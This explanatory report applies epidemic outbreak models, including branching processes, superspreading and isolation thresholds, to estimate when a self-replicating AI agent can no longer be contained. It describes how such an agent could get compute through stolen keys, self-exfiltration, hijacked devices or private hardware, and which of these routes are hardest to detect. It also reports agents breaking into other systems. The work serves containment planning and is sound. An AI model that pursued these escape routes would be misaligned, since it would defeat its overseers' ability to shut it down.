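# Estimating when an AI agent spreading across computers can no longer be contained

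## What does it mean to contain a spreading AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it take actions on a computer, such as running commands, browsing websites or spending money. Almost every agent today runs where a person or company started it, and whoever started it can stop it. A spreading agent would get access to more computers on its own and start more agents on them, which would do the same. To contain it, people would have to find and shut down the running agents faster than new ones appeared.

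Other fields have faced this problem. Epidemiologists ask how long health services have to stop an outbreak while the cases are few, and network engineers ask the same about a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. A handful of people can end the spread early on, but later even a very large effort may fail, so it is useful to know roughly when that change happens. As of December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a population of AI agents sustaining itself outside human control, though researchers have seen several of the separate steps.

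### What an agent needs in order to run somewhere new

To run on a new machine, an agent needs weights, software, compute and access. The weights are the files of numbers that make up the trained model, and they must be present wherever the model runs. The software passes the model's instructions to the computer and returns the results. Compute means processors, mainly GPUs, the chips that run most large models. Access is whatever lets a program start on that machine and stay there, such as an account, a password or a paid bill. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication similarly, as an agent deploying its weights, application code and runtime environment on other machines without human supervision. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, adds that the agent must keep its access and avoid coming back under human control.

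The new agents don't have to run on the first agent's weights. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) describes three possibilities. An agent could steal the keys to a commercial AI service and run more agents through it, in which case the weights never leave the provider's servers. It could download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the files for anyone to use. Or it could take its own weights out of its developer's systems, which researchers call self-exfiltration. The source of the weights makes a large difference to containment, because a provider can cut off stolen keys in an afternoon once it knows which ones they are, but nobody can recall files that thousands of people have already downloaded.

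An agent can get compute in three broad ways. One is to rent it, if it has money. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say an agent can pay its own way only if its expected revenue over some period at least covers the cost of running the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. In April 2026 they still found only limited evidence that agents could do this for long.

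An agent can also use other people's machines without permission. Criminals already secretly use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and Crawley and Tanaka treat this practice, called cryptojacking, as a precedent. The machines don't need to be powerful. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026), an Anthropic study of cheap connected devices such as Android TV boxes, reports that a small model got an AI model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested.

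Finally, an agent could acquire its own hardware through a person or company willing to buy it, house it and pay for the electricity. This is probably the slowest way to grow, but it may be the hardest to notice, since there is no cloud company monitoring the account and no hijacked device whose owner might notice it slowing down. A cloud company can remove copies from the servers it rents out, and the owner of a hijacked device can remove copies from it, but removing them from hardware in a private building may require police with a warrant.

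### The origin of the idea

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave this cluster of abilities a name in 2023, when the organisation was still changing its own name from ARC Evals. It called them "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, count an AI system as capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

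- make money
- turn money or other resources into more computing power
- install its own weights and software on new systems, and improve itself
- notice when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

Kinniment and colleagues built four agents on the then-current models GPT-4 and an early Claude, and tested them on twelve tasks, most of them much easier than autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) itself. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, and the researchers judged them far from capable of ARA.

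The definition does not require a system to be able to escape by taking its own weights from its developer. Kinniment and colleagues left this ability out because they wanted a threshold that would still be informative after someone had leaked or stolen the weights.

AI companies included the idea in their safety policies, which set out the abilities in a model that would require them to add safeguards. Past versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy both tracked autonomous replication, according to Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026). Anthropic's version gave more weight to attack. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) quotes Anthropic as asking, among other things, whether a model could survive "in the absence of human intervention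 to stop the model".

A capability threshold describes what a model can do if nobody interferes. To estimate whether people can contain it, we also need to know how fast copies appear, how soon someone notices, and how many copies responders can shut down in a day.

### Escape, copying and self-sustaining spread

Talk of "rogue AI" tends to run three events together.

An agent leaves its test environment when it acts on systems that its developers meant to keep out of its reach. The most prominent case is the multi-day attack that OpenAI agents carried out on the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, which METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, says that AI agents have already broken into other people's systems and broken out of confinement, but that full escape is still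 hypothetical. The distinction matters because an agent can reach a stranger's server while its weights stay on its developer's machines, in which case the developer can still switch it off.

To copy itself once, an agent has to get a second working instance running on another machine. Researchers have seen this several times in tests they set up for the purpose. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* reports it for 11 of the 32 systems it covers. In May 2026 Palisade's agents did it along a chain of machines, which were vulnerable by design, as Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* points out. Zhou and Freeman found in October that GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had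 to do them in sequence.

Some critics dispute that the Anthropic experiments amount to self-replication. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records the objections that the set-ups were simplified and that the controlling model ran elsewhere. Zhou and Freeman concede the simplification, which is a matter of degree. The second objection is more serious where it applies, because a device controlled by a model on another machine extends the existing agent rather than adding a new one.

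In measuring spread, a copy is one running agent that can help start further agents. Crawley and Tanaka use essentially this rule. A stored file of weights, a newly seized computer and a restarted program do not count as new copies. A controller and the subagents it directs count as one copy if they act as one system. An agent that somebody else started counts from the moment it joins in, even if it runs on a different model.

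A population sustains itself when additions of this kind keep up with losses from shutdowns, expired credentials and exhausted budgets. Nobody has observed a self-sustaining population. One successful copy is weak evidence that a population can sustain itself, since the new copy may be unable to copy itself (RepliBench includes a task that tests this) or may disappear before it does. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) further requires anyone who claims that a deployed population is evolving to show that inherited differences affect which lines of descent leave successors. A population that doesn't meet this requirement could still be very hard to get rid of.

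### Growth and delay

Suppose one copy gets loose and the number of copies doubles every two days. After ten days there are 32.

This pattern can arise if each copy starts two others two days after its own start and is then removed. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new copies that one copy starts before it is removed, which here is 2. R0 is the value of R before anyone responds. The generation time is the average time between the start of a copy and the start of the copies it makes, here two days. The population grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1, and the generation time determines how fast. With an R of 2 but a generation time of two weeks, the population would need seventy days to reach 32.

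The growth rate, r, combines the two into the net proportional increase in the number of copies per unit of time. The doubling time is 0.693 divided by r, so a doubling time of two days corresponds to an r of about 0.35 per day. The two-day figure is invented, but it is consistent with Zhou and Freeman's suggestion of a doubling time of days for a replicator running on household devices.

Suppose a security team notices the copies on day 10. The detection delay, which is the time from the first copy outside control to the moment someone recognises it, is then ten days. The team spends four more days working out what it is dealing with and getting permission to act. Those four days are the response delay, the time from detection to the start of effective removal. When removal starts on day 14, there are 128 copies.

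Whether this is too late depends on the team's removal capacity, C, the largest number of copies it can shut down per unit of time. Suppose C is 20 copies a day. At this growth rate, a population of 58 copies adds about 20 a day, so beyond 58 the population keeps growing even if the team works at full capacity. The population passes 58 a little before the end of day 12. The intervention window, the time between detection and the point of no return, was therefore less than two days, and the team needed four.

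Detection may take longer than ten days. Anthropic discovered only in August 2026 that one of its models had been involved in an incident in January, after an earlier search of its records had missed the relevant files. An agent doubling every two days over that period would have passed a billion copies in about sixty days, though it would more likely have run out of usable machines first. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what the agents can do.

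The example also assumes that a copy does as well alone as with other copies. If copies collaborate, there may be a critical population size below which the population shrinks and above which it grows. A small group could then look harmless in a test even though a larger group of the same agents could grow.

### Three meanings of "point of no return"

The point of no return is the state beyond which a specified response can no longer eliminate every copy of the agent. People may use the phrase for three quite different situations.

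Removal may be physically impossible, though this is rare in the strict sense, because every running copy needs electricity and somebody could in principle cut it off. But responders would usually not know where to do so. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as relatively straightforward while the AI systems stay inside datacentres, but warns that finding the hardware a rogue AI runs on could be "very difficult or effectively impossible". Responders may also face a reservoir, meaning stored weights or dormant copies from which spread can restart. Cutting off electricity would not remove copies stored on unplugged disks.

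New copies may appear faster than responders can remove them, even if responders could shut down any particular copy. Qu and colleagues use this criterion when they call an agent's lineage persistent once the rate of starting viable copies exceeds the rate of takedowns. The team in the example is also in this situation. More staff or better tools can reverse it, at least for a time.

Removing every copy of a spreading AI agent may do more harm than society will accept. Disconnecting a country's networks might well stop the copies, but it might also stop hospitals and payment systems. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the argument that people can always switch a computer off assumes, among other things, that doing so creates no greater hazard. If shutting systems down would create a greater hazard, a government may give up on eradication, which removes every copy, and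 settle for suppression, which keeps their number low. Anthropic has raised a similar prospect. In a passage quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), the company advised hardening systems against replicators while preparing for a world "where they are here to stay".

These limits can be far apart, and responders will probably reach the cost limit long before the physical one. Anyone estimating when containment fails therefore has to specify the response they assume. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) matches responses to the severity of the incident, with options extending to network shutdown, denial of computing infrastructure and coordinated international action. An estimate should also include the goal, because a response that has no hope of eradicating the agent may still be more than enough to suppress it.

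The invented outbreak shows how much containment depends on removal capacity. If the team could shut down 200 copies a day instead of 20, and nothing else changed, its limit would rise from 58 copies to about 577, which the population would not reach until day 18. Removal would start on day 14, with 128 copies running, and succeed within a day. But the tenfold increase in capacity would delay the deadline by less than a week, because the population grows tenfold in that time.

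## How do outbreak models decide whether spread can be stopped?

The invented outbreak above grew on a fixed schedule because every copy started exactly two others. Diseases spread less regularly. One person with influenza may infect nobody, while another infects half a classroom. When only a few people are ill, these differences can determine whether an outbreak happens at all. Epidemiologists have calculated the probability of an outbreak and how much a response can change it.

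### Why some outbreaks end by themselves

Outbreak models have the branching process as their basic tool. In it, each case independently produces a random number of new cases. The model suits the beginning of an epidemic, when there are still plenty of people to infect, and Jacob (2010) notes in *Branching Processes* that several researchers have used it for that purpose.

An outbreak is certain to end if R, now counted in cases rather than copies, is below 1. A single case then leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases, counting itself, so even an R of 0.9 gives only ten. An outbreak with an R of exactly 1 also ends eventually, unless every case produces exactly one other, but it may take a very long time.

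When R, the average number of people each case infects, is above 1, an outbreak can grow without limit, but it can also die out by chance in its first few generations. Let q be the chance that an outbreak starting from one case dies out. This happens only if the chain of infections started by each person that case infects also dies out. If the case infects j people, the chance of this is q^j, so q must equal the average of q^j over all possible values of j, weighted by their probabilities. When R is above 1, this equation has a solution below 1, which is the chance of extinction.

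The simplest example is a disease that people pass on at a constant rate and recover from at a constant rate. R is then the first rate divided by the second. The next event in a case's history is a recovery with probability 1/(1 + R) and a new infection with probability R/(1 + R). A recovery ends the line. An infection leaves two cases, whose lines both die out with probability q². So

q = 1/(1 + R) + q² × R/(1 + R)

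which has the solutions 1 and 1/R. For an R above 1, the chance of extinction is 1/R. At an R of 1.5 that is 67%, so two introductions out of three come to nothing even if nobody does anything about them.

The chance that an outbreak dies out by luck falls quickly as the number of cases rises. *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* (2020) gives the chance of a major epidemic from n initial cases as 1 − (1/R0)^n, provided there are plenty of people left to infect and the lines of infection are independent. At an R0 of 1.5, an outbreak that starts with ten cases dies out by luck only about 2% of the time.

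A few failed introductions are therefore poor evidence that a disease cannot spread. At an R of 1.5, three introductions in a row would all fail about 30% of the time.

### Superspreading

The 67% depends on how much cases differ in how many people they infect, and in many diseases they differ more than the constant-rate model allows. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues (2005), in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, pointed out that R0 is an average and can hide large differences between individuals. These differences were obvious in the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, when a few patients infected unusually large numbers of people.

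Modellers usually describe the variation using a negative binomial distribution with mean R and dispersion parameter k. The variance is R + R²/k, so a smaller k means fewer people cause more of the infections. A k of 1 gives the same chance of extinction as the constant-rate case. For SARS, modellers commonly use Lloyd-Smith and colleagues' estimate of 0.16 for k.

With an R of 1.5 and a k of 0.16, about 69% of cases infect nobody, compared with 40% in the constant-rate case. A single introduction dies out about 90% of the time instead of 67%, and ten introductions all die out about 34% of the time instead of 2%.

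But the average outbreak size across all introductions, including those that fail, is the same in both cases, so the outbreaks that survive must be larger with superspreading. After many generations, surviving outbreaks have about ten times as many cases as this average when k is 0.16, and three times as many when the rate is constant. Superspreading therefore makes an outbreak less likely to take hold, but leaves responders less time if it does.

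Estimates of k are often rough. For COVID-19, *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* puts k at around 0.1, which would mean that about 10% of cases caused 80% of transmission. The systematic review cited in *Quantifying individual-level heterogeneity in infectiousness and susceptibility through household studies* found estimates from 0.01 to 0.72. At an R of 1.5, the chance that an outbreak starting from a single case dies out would be about 71% if k were 0.72 and more than 99% if k were 0.01.

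In principle, responders can exploit superspreading by targeting the few people or places that cause most infections. In their 2026 review *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, Thompson, Bansal and colleagues suggest tracing backwards from an infected person to whoever infected them, which tends to lead to superspreaders. They also warn that high-risk people and settings are hard to identify.

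### How to get R from the growth rate

During a real outbreak, health agencies can rarely count how many people each case infects, so they estimate the average, R, from the growth rate, r, of daily new cases. This calculation also requires the generation time. *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers* (Wallinga and Lipsitch, 2006) showed that R depends on the full distribution of generation times, not just their average.

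Suppose that new infections grow at a steady rate r. The people who caught the disease a days ago did so when there were fewer new infections per day than now, by a factor of e^(−ra). Each of them infects R others in total, spread over time according to g(a), the distribution of generation times. The infections they cause today, added up over every possible a, must equal all of today's infections. Dividing both sides by today's number gives

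1 = R × ∫ e^(−ra) g(a) da

so R depends on the shape of the whole distribution. If every generation time is exactly T, then R = e^(rT). If the generation times follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few very long ones, then R = 1 + rT. Wallinga and Lipsitch proved that the first formula gives the highest R compatible with a given r and T.

For influenza, the choice of formula makes little difference. In the 1918 pandemic, the number of cases in a typical American city grew at 0.20 per day, and a study of Japanese households found a mean generation time of 2.85 days. The two formulas give R values of 1.77 and 1.57, while the observed generation times give 1.73.

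For hepatitis C, the estimate of R, the average number of people each infected person infects, depends heavily on how much generation times are assumed to vary. The disease spreads slowly, but its generation time, the time between one person's infection and the infections they cause, averages about 20 years. With a growth rate of 0.096 per year, R could be 2.9 if generation times follow an exponential distribution or 6.8 if they are all the same. A response has to prevent more than 1 − 1/R of transmission to stop a disease from spreading, so the target could be 66% or 85%.

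The same relation works in the other direction. If the generation times in the invented outbreak had still averaged two days but followed an exponential distribution, the growth rate would have been 0.5 per day and the doubling time 1.4 days instead of two.

### Transmission before symptoms

Health services stopped SARS without a vaccine, largely by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. In *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004) concluded that whether these measures would stop another disease depends about as much on when people become infectious as on R0.

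Isolation can only start once somebody notices that a person is ill. Fraser and colleagues therefore defined θ as the share of transmission that happens before symptoms appear, or from people who never develop any. If a fraction ε of patients go into isolation as soon as they have symptoms, the reproduction number falls from R0 to

R0 × (1 − ε + εθ)

With perfect isolation (ε = 1) this is R0 × θ, so isolation alone can stop an outbreak only if θ is less than 1/R0, meaning that the average infected person infects fewer than one other before showing symptoms.

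Fraser and colleagues estimated both quantities for four diseases. They compared six strategies, which isolated 100%, 90% or 75% of symptomatic patients, with or without perfect contact tracing.

| Disease | R0 | θ | Could isolation and tracing control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 in Hong Kong | under 11% | Yes, with effective isolation alone |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | 0–20% | Yes, with both |
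| Pandemic influenza | under 21 | 30–50% | Very difficult, even with both at 90% |
| HIV | up to about 5 | over 80% | No, not in the early stages |

SARS and HIV have overlapping R0 values, but if both had an R0 of 4, perfect isolation would reduce the reproduction number to 0.44 for SARS and leave it above 3 for HIV.

Contact tracing adds little when θ, the share of transmission that occurs before or without symptoms, is very low, because isolation alone is enough. It also adds little when θ is very high, because tracers reach contacts too late. At values in between, it can cut transmission by up to a further factor of four, as long as more than 90% of symptomatic patients are isolated. The simple equations exaggerated this benefit when isolation was incomplete, because patients who are never isolated also never name their contacts to tracers. Fraser and colleagues corrected for this by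 simulating individual people instead.

These are best-case results because they assume that isolation starts as soon as symptoms appear. If isolation is delayed, patients infect more people first. Fraser and colleagues account for this by redefining θ as the share of transmission that happens before isolation. Late in the SARS outbreak, patients in Hong Kong were still waiting two days or more to enter hospital.

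One advantage of θ is that contact tracers can measure it early, from the first few hundred cases, by checking how many people caught the disease from somebody without symptoms. It is harder to interpret once a response is under way. Thompson and colleagues point out that θ rises if people with symptoms start to stay at home, so an increase can be a sign that the response is working.

### Simulating isolation and contact tracing

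In February 2020, as COVID-19 was spreading beyond China, *Feasibility of controlling COVID-19 outbreaks by isolation of cases and contacts* (Hellewell, Abbott and colleagues, 2020) combined these ideas in one simulation. It used a branching process with the SARS value of k, 0.16, and started with 5, 20 or 40 cases. For each case, the simulation drew a number of potential infections and a time for each. A potential infection happened only if the infecting person was not yet in isolation at that time.

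In the model by Hellewell and colleagues, tracers found 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the people whom known cases had infected. Traced people went into isolation as soon as they had symptoms. The others isolated after an average delay of 3.8 days in the short-delay version, based on Singapore late in the SARS outbreak, or 9.1 days in the long-delay version, based on the first weeks in Wuhan. The team ran each combination of settings 1,000 times. They counted an outbreak as controlled if there were no new infections between weeks 12 and 16, and as uncontrolled if it reached 5,000 cases.

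The share of contacts that had to be traced to control most outbreaks rose with R0, from less than half at an R0 of 1.5 to more than 70% at 2.5 and more than 90% at 3.5.

The main scenario had an R0 of 2.5, 20 initial cases, the short delay and 15% of transmission before symptoms. Controlling about nine in ten simulated outbreaks required tracing 80% of contacts. By the rule of Fraser and colleagues, this disease should be easy to control, because perfect isolation would reduce R to about 0.38. Most of the difference comes from the delay in isolating patients. The simulated patients passed on most of their infections within a few days of their first symptoms, so isolating them on day four was too late to prevent many of those infections. Tracing helped mainly because traced patients were isolated without this delay.

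With 80% of contacts traced, the long delay reduced the share of outbreaks controlled from 89% to 31%. The share fell almost as far, to 37%, if 10% of infected people never had symptoms.

The number of initial cases also mattered. With five initial cases, more than 40% of outbreaks ended without contact tracing, but much of this was due to chance. At an R0 of 2.5 and a k of 0.16, transmission from all five cases would die out about 32% of the time with no response. With 40 initial cases, even tracing 80% of contacts controlled fewer than 80% of outbreaks.

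Hellewell and colleagues conclude in their abstract that highly effective tracing and isolation would be enough in most scenarios, but in their discussion they conclude that the two measures alone are insufficient in most plausible ones. Both statements can be true if "highly effective" tracing is implausible, and there is reason to think it often is. Many of the outbreaks controlled in their simulation peaked at 25 to 100 new cases a week. If each case has 20 contacts, tracers would have to find 2,000 people for 100 cases. The simulation did not limit how many people tracers could handle, but real teams have a limit.

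*Effective contact tracing for COVID-19*, a systematic review of 32 studies, concludes that health services have two to three days from a person's first symptoms to isolate them and quarantine at least 80% of their contacts. The 18 modelling studies consistently found that prompt and thorough tracing could stop the disease. The 14 observational studies also linked tracing with better control, but the reviewers rated that evidence as very uncertain, so it remains unclear how often tracing works in practice.

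### Containing influenza at its source

Fraser and colleagues judged pandemic influenza very difficult to control by isolation and contact tracing. A year later, some of the same researchers tested a much larger response in *Strategies for containing an emerging influenza pandemic in Southeast Asia* (Ferguson, Cummings and colleagues, 2005). The study simulated the 85 million people living in and around Thailand, with their households, schools, workplaces and travel. Each simulated outbreak began with one infected person in the countryside.

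Ferguson and colleagues estimated a generation time of only 2.6 days and used it to estimate an R0 of about 1.8 for the 1918 pandemic. At an R0 of 1.5 with no response, the simulated outbreak stayed mostly near where it began for the first 30 days. It became a nationwide epidemic between days 60 and 90, so a response had to work before then.

The main tool was preventive treatment with antiviral drugs, starting once health services had detected 20 cases and reaching people two days after each new case was detected. The researchers then widened the response step by step:

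- Treating only the households, schools and workplaces of known cases gave a 90% chance of success only up to an R0 of 1.25.
- Treating everyone within five kilometres of a case could contain a virus with an R0 of 1.5, using two million courses of the drug on average.
- A version that used fewer drugs, combined with closing nearby schools and workplaces, succeeded more than 90% of the time at 1.7.
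- Restricting movement around the affected area instead of closing schools and workplaces raised the limit to 1.8, and using all of these measures together raised it to 1.9.

These percentages cover only outbreaks that would otherwise have become large and leave out the many that die out early by chance. Hellewell and colleagues' figures include those outbreaks, so the two sets of results are hard to compare directly.

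Ferguson and colleagues list six conditions for a high chance of containment. Health services must identify the first cluster of cases quickly. They must then detect further cases and deliver treatment within about 48 hours, reach more than 90% of the people they are trying to treat, and have at least three million courses of the drug in stock. Both the population and other countries must cooperate. Even if all six conditions were met, the researchers thought containment unlikely above an R0 of 1.8, which was their estimate for 1918. They also expected that governments would have to act before anyone knew a new virus's R0 precisely.

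Successful containment typically happened before health services had detected 200 cases. Even a failed attempt could delay the wider epidemic by about a month, which the researchers considered valuable for producing a vaccine.

Longini, Nizam and colleagues (2005), in *Containing Pandemic Influenza at the Source*, reached a similar result with a different simulation, in which a prepared response had a high chance of success if R0 was below 1.6. (The two teams shared an author, so the studies were not entirely independent.)

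Detection may be the hardest condition to meet. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports simulations in which the chance of a wider outbreak was below 10% for R0 values under 1.5. Most containment failures were escapes that nobody detected. Responders contained almost every escape they noticed in time, and half of all contained outbreaks involved no more than three infections.

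### What the models assume

All of these results depend on assumptions about who meets whom. Fraser and colleagues assumed that everybody in a community is equally likely to catch the disease, and a basic branching process puts no limit on how many people can be infected. Ferguson and colleagues modelled households and workplaces more realistically, but they still had to guess how people behave when schools close. They cautiously assumed that those sent home would double their contacts within the household and have 50% more random contacts elsewhere.

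If the people who infect the most others are also the most likely to catch the disease, many of them will catch it early and growth will then slow. *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases* warns that growth doesn't slow in this way when superspreaders are more infectious for biological reasons, so they can drive the outbreak for as long as it lasts.

The models also hold most of their parameters constant, although these change during a long outbreak. Viruses evolve. Thompson and colleagues give the example of the Alpha variant of COVID-19, which caused a surge of cases in the UK and forced the government to impose strict new measures. People also change their behaviour, usually becoming more careful when they see the danger. An estimate of R from the first weeks may therefore be too low or too high a few months later.

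Finally, the models assume a good deal of compliance. Hellewell and colleagues assumed that every patient with symptoms is eventually reported and that isolation then prevents all further infection. But people may avoid doctors because a disease carries a stigma, or break quarantine because they can't afford to lose the income. It doesn't take many of them to change the outcome. In Fraser and colleagues' formula, with the highest Hong Kong estimate of R0 for SARS and a θ of 11%, isolating 90% of patients lowers the reproduction number to 0.80 and the outbreak ends, but isolating 75% lowers it only to 1.33 and the outbreak grows.

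## How do these models apply to an agent that must obtain its own compute?

A virus gets everything it needs from the next person it infects. An agent has to obtain a machine or an account, put the weights and software on it and keep it running, and any of these steps can fail. Most quantities in the outbreak models still have a counterpart:

| In an epidemic | For a spreading agent |
|---|---|
| Susceptible person | A machine or account that an agent could obtain |
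| Exposure | An attempt to start a copy there |
| Infection | A working copy that can help start others |
| Latent period | The time a new copy needs before it can do so |
| Recovery or death | Shutdown, expired credentials or an unpaid bill |
| Immunity | A repaired flaw or a closed account |

Epidemic models fit such an agent imperfectly in two ways. First, a person usually has one case of influenza at a time, but a single stolen account might run fifty copies of the agent, and one copy of a large model might occupy eight chips. Estimates therefore have to count copies, not machines. Second, immunity is less common. If one copy stops paying for a rented server, another copy can rent it the same afternoon.

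### Growth when each copy works alone

In October 2026 Crawley and Tanaka turned a mapping of this kind into an equation. In its simplest version the copies don't help each other. Each one keeps trying to start more copies, and four numbers describe how that goes:

- q, the chance that an attempt succeeds
- κ, the average number of copies gained per success
- μ, the share of existing copies lost during one attempt
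- τ, the average length of an attempt.

While one round of attempts is under way, N copies gain κqN new ones on average and lose μN. Dividing the difference by N and by the time it takes gives the growth rate:

r = (κq − μ)/τ

R follows from the same numbers. A copy that faces a chance μ of removal in each round lasts 1/μ rounds on average, and it starts κq copies in each of them, so

R = κq/μ

The population grows only if R is above 1, which means that q must be above μ/κ. This is the break-even success chance.

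Suppose an attempt takes two days, succeeds 25% of the time and yields two copies, while 20% of copies disappear in each round. Then R is 2.5, the growth rate is 0.15 per day and the population doubles every 4.6 days. The break-even success chance is 10%. If responders remove 40% of copies in each round instead of 20%, R falls to 1.25 and the doubling time rises to 14 days. If they remove more than 50%, the population shrinks.

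The length of an attempt does not appear in the formula for R, but it can still affect R, because people's schedules and the due dates of bills don't depend on how fast agents work. Suppose about 10% of copies disappear each day, however fast they work. If agents learn to complete an attempt in one day instead of two, the share lost per attempt halves, R doubles to 5 and the doubling time falls to 1.7 days. Faster agents therefore make more attempts per week and lose a smaller share of copies during each one.

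R and the growth rate don't measure how unevenly successes occur. A population whose attempts succeed only 1% of the time, but yield fifty copies when they do, has the same R (2.5) and growth rate (0.15 per day) as the population above. If successes and removals happen at constant rates, the descendants of a single copy die out about 96% of the time in this population, compared with about 52% in the earlier one. Like a disease with superspreading, an agent that depends on rare, large successes will probably fail many times before it takes hold.

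### Growth when copies work together

The basic model has no critical population size, because the numbers of copies gained and lost are both proportional to the number that exist. A population that shrinks at 16 copies therefore also shrinks at 16,000.

Collaboration changes this, as biologists have seen in animals. In 1932 the ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. If a species depends strongly enough on such help, a small population dies out and a large one grows, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect. Crawley and Tanaka's main result is that a population of AI agents could behave the same way.

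In their collaborative version, all N copies work on one shared attempt, and its chance of success, p(N), rises with N. To find out how quickly it rises, they treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each extra step of depth multiplies the number of paths to explore by a constant factor. They also assume that each extra step solves a constant share of the cases that are still unsolved. The work therefore grows exponentially with depth while the failures shrink exponentially, so the failure rate falls as a power of the work done. If the copies divide the search among themselves without duplicating effort, the work is proportional to N, and

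p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the chance that a tested group of N_ref agents succeeds. The exponent β is the collaboration gain, so each doubling of the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β).

A success is assumed to bring κ new copies for every existing one, so the growth rate is the same as before with p(N) in place of q. The population breaks even when p(N) equals μ/κ, which Crawley and Tanaka call p_crit. Solving for N gives the critical population size:

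N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

This has a solution only if κ is larger than μ. Otherwise the population would shrink even if every attempt succeeded.

In their worked example, a laboratory tests groups of up to 16 agents and finds that the largest group succeeds 10% of the time. Break-even is 20%, and β is 0.035. The failure rate has to fall from 90% to 80%, but a doubling of the population reduces it by only 2.4% of its value, so this takes nearly five doublings:

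N_crit = 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463

With 16 agents, R is 0.5, so the population in the laboratory would die out quickly. R would rise to 1.4 with 10,000 agents, even though each agent would be no more capable.

### How much the threshold depends on the assumptions

The figure of 463 is an illustration, and small changes in the inputs change it greatly. If the group of 16 succeeds 15% of the time instead of 10%, the threshold falls to about 90. If the break-even rate is 30% instead of 20%, the threshold rises 45-fold, to about 21,000. Defenders could cause that rise by increasing losses by half. The threshold is this sensitive because the formula raises a ratio to the power 1/β, which is nearly 29 when β is 0.035. An estimate of the threshold therefore can't be trusted to within a factor of ten unless p_ref, p_crit and β are known very well.

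The model assumes that the share of copies lost stays constant as the population grows. That share might instead rise, because large populations are easier to notice, or fall, because responders can remove only so many copies a day. In the earlier invented outbreak, the team's limit of 20 removals a day was about a third of a population of 58 but would be only 2% of a population of 1,000. A limit on removals therefore creates a critical population size even if the copies never collaborate. A real outbreak could have both this threshold and one created by collaboration, and the population would take off if the two effects together brought gains above losses.

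The model assumes unlimited compute, since κ stays the same however many machines the population occupies. This assumption causes little error early on. Suppose there are M obtainable machines, each copy needs one, and an attempt fails if the machine is already taken. In the basic model, the population then levels off at M × (1 − 1/R), or 60% of the machines when R is 2.5. When it occupies 1% of the machines, its growth rate is still more than 98% of the original rate. Scarcity could therefore limit the population's eventual size without giving responders much extra time at the beginning.

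The third assumption, that one success brings gains in proportion to the whole population, is harder to defend. It fits a discovery that every copy can use at once, each on a different machine, but not a stolen account with room for fifty copies, because the account has the same room whether ten agents or ten thousand worked to obtain it. If each success added fifty copies and 20% of copies disappeared in each round, the population could never exceed 250, even if every attempt succeeded, so it could never reach the threshold of 463 in the worked example.

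The equation follows the expected population, which works well when hundreds of copies make separate attempts. It can mislead in the collaborative version, where the whole population makes one attempt at a time and gains either a great deal or nothing. Suppose κ is 1, μ is 20% and the success chance is 25%, which in the worked example corresponds to about 2,900 copies. A success multiplies the population by 1.8 and a failure multiplies it by 0.8, so the expected population grows by 5% per round. Yet a population that succeeds exactly once in four rounds ends up 8% smaller than it began. The average rises only because a few lucky populations become enormous. A typical population would need about 7,800 copies to grow, while the expected population grows above 463. The difference is much smaller if gains and losses per round are small. With a κ of 0.1 and a μ of 2%, a typical population would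 need about 615 copies.

Crawley and Tanaka themselves test what happens if the useful work does not grow in proportion to the number of copies. With the other inputs unchanged, they find:

| Useful work as the population grows | Populations that grow |
|---|---|
| Rises in proportion | Above about 463 |
| Rises more slowly (as N to the power 0.72) | Above about 1,714 |
| Levels off, on a scale of 1,500 copies | Above about 550 |
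| Peaks at 1,500 copies and then falls | Between about 761 and 2,610 |

The last two cases may have no threshold, because every population shrinks if β is below about 0.026 when work levels off, or about 0.033 when it peaks. Copies that get in each other's way could also avoid the upper limit in the last row by splitting into separate groups or standing idle.

### From 16 agents to 10,000

Estimating β requires measuring how success changes with the number of agents. For security tasks, the published data that Crawley and Tanaka found cover at most 16 agents. OpenAI reported results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol on SEC-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit known software flaws. The fitted values of β range from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the model was set to do. In the worked example, a β of 0.025 gives a threshold of about 1,800,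 and a β of 0.069 gives a threshold of about 88.

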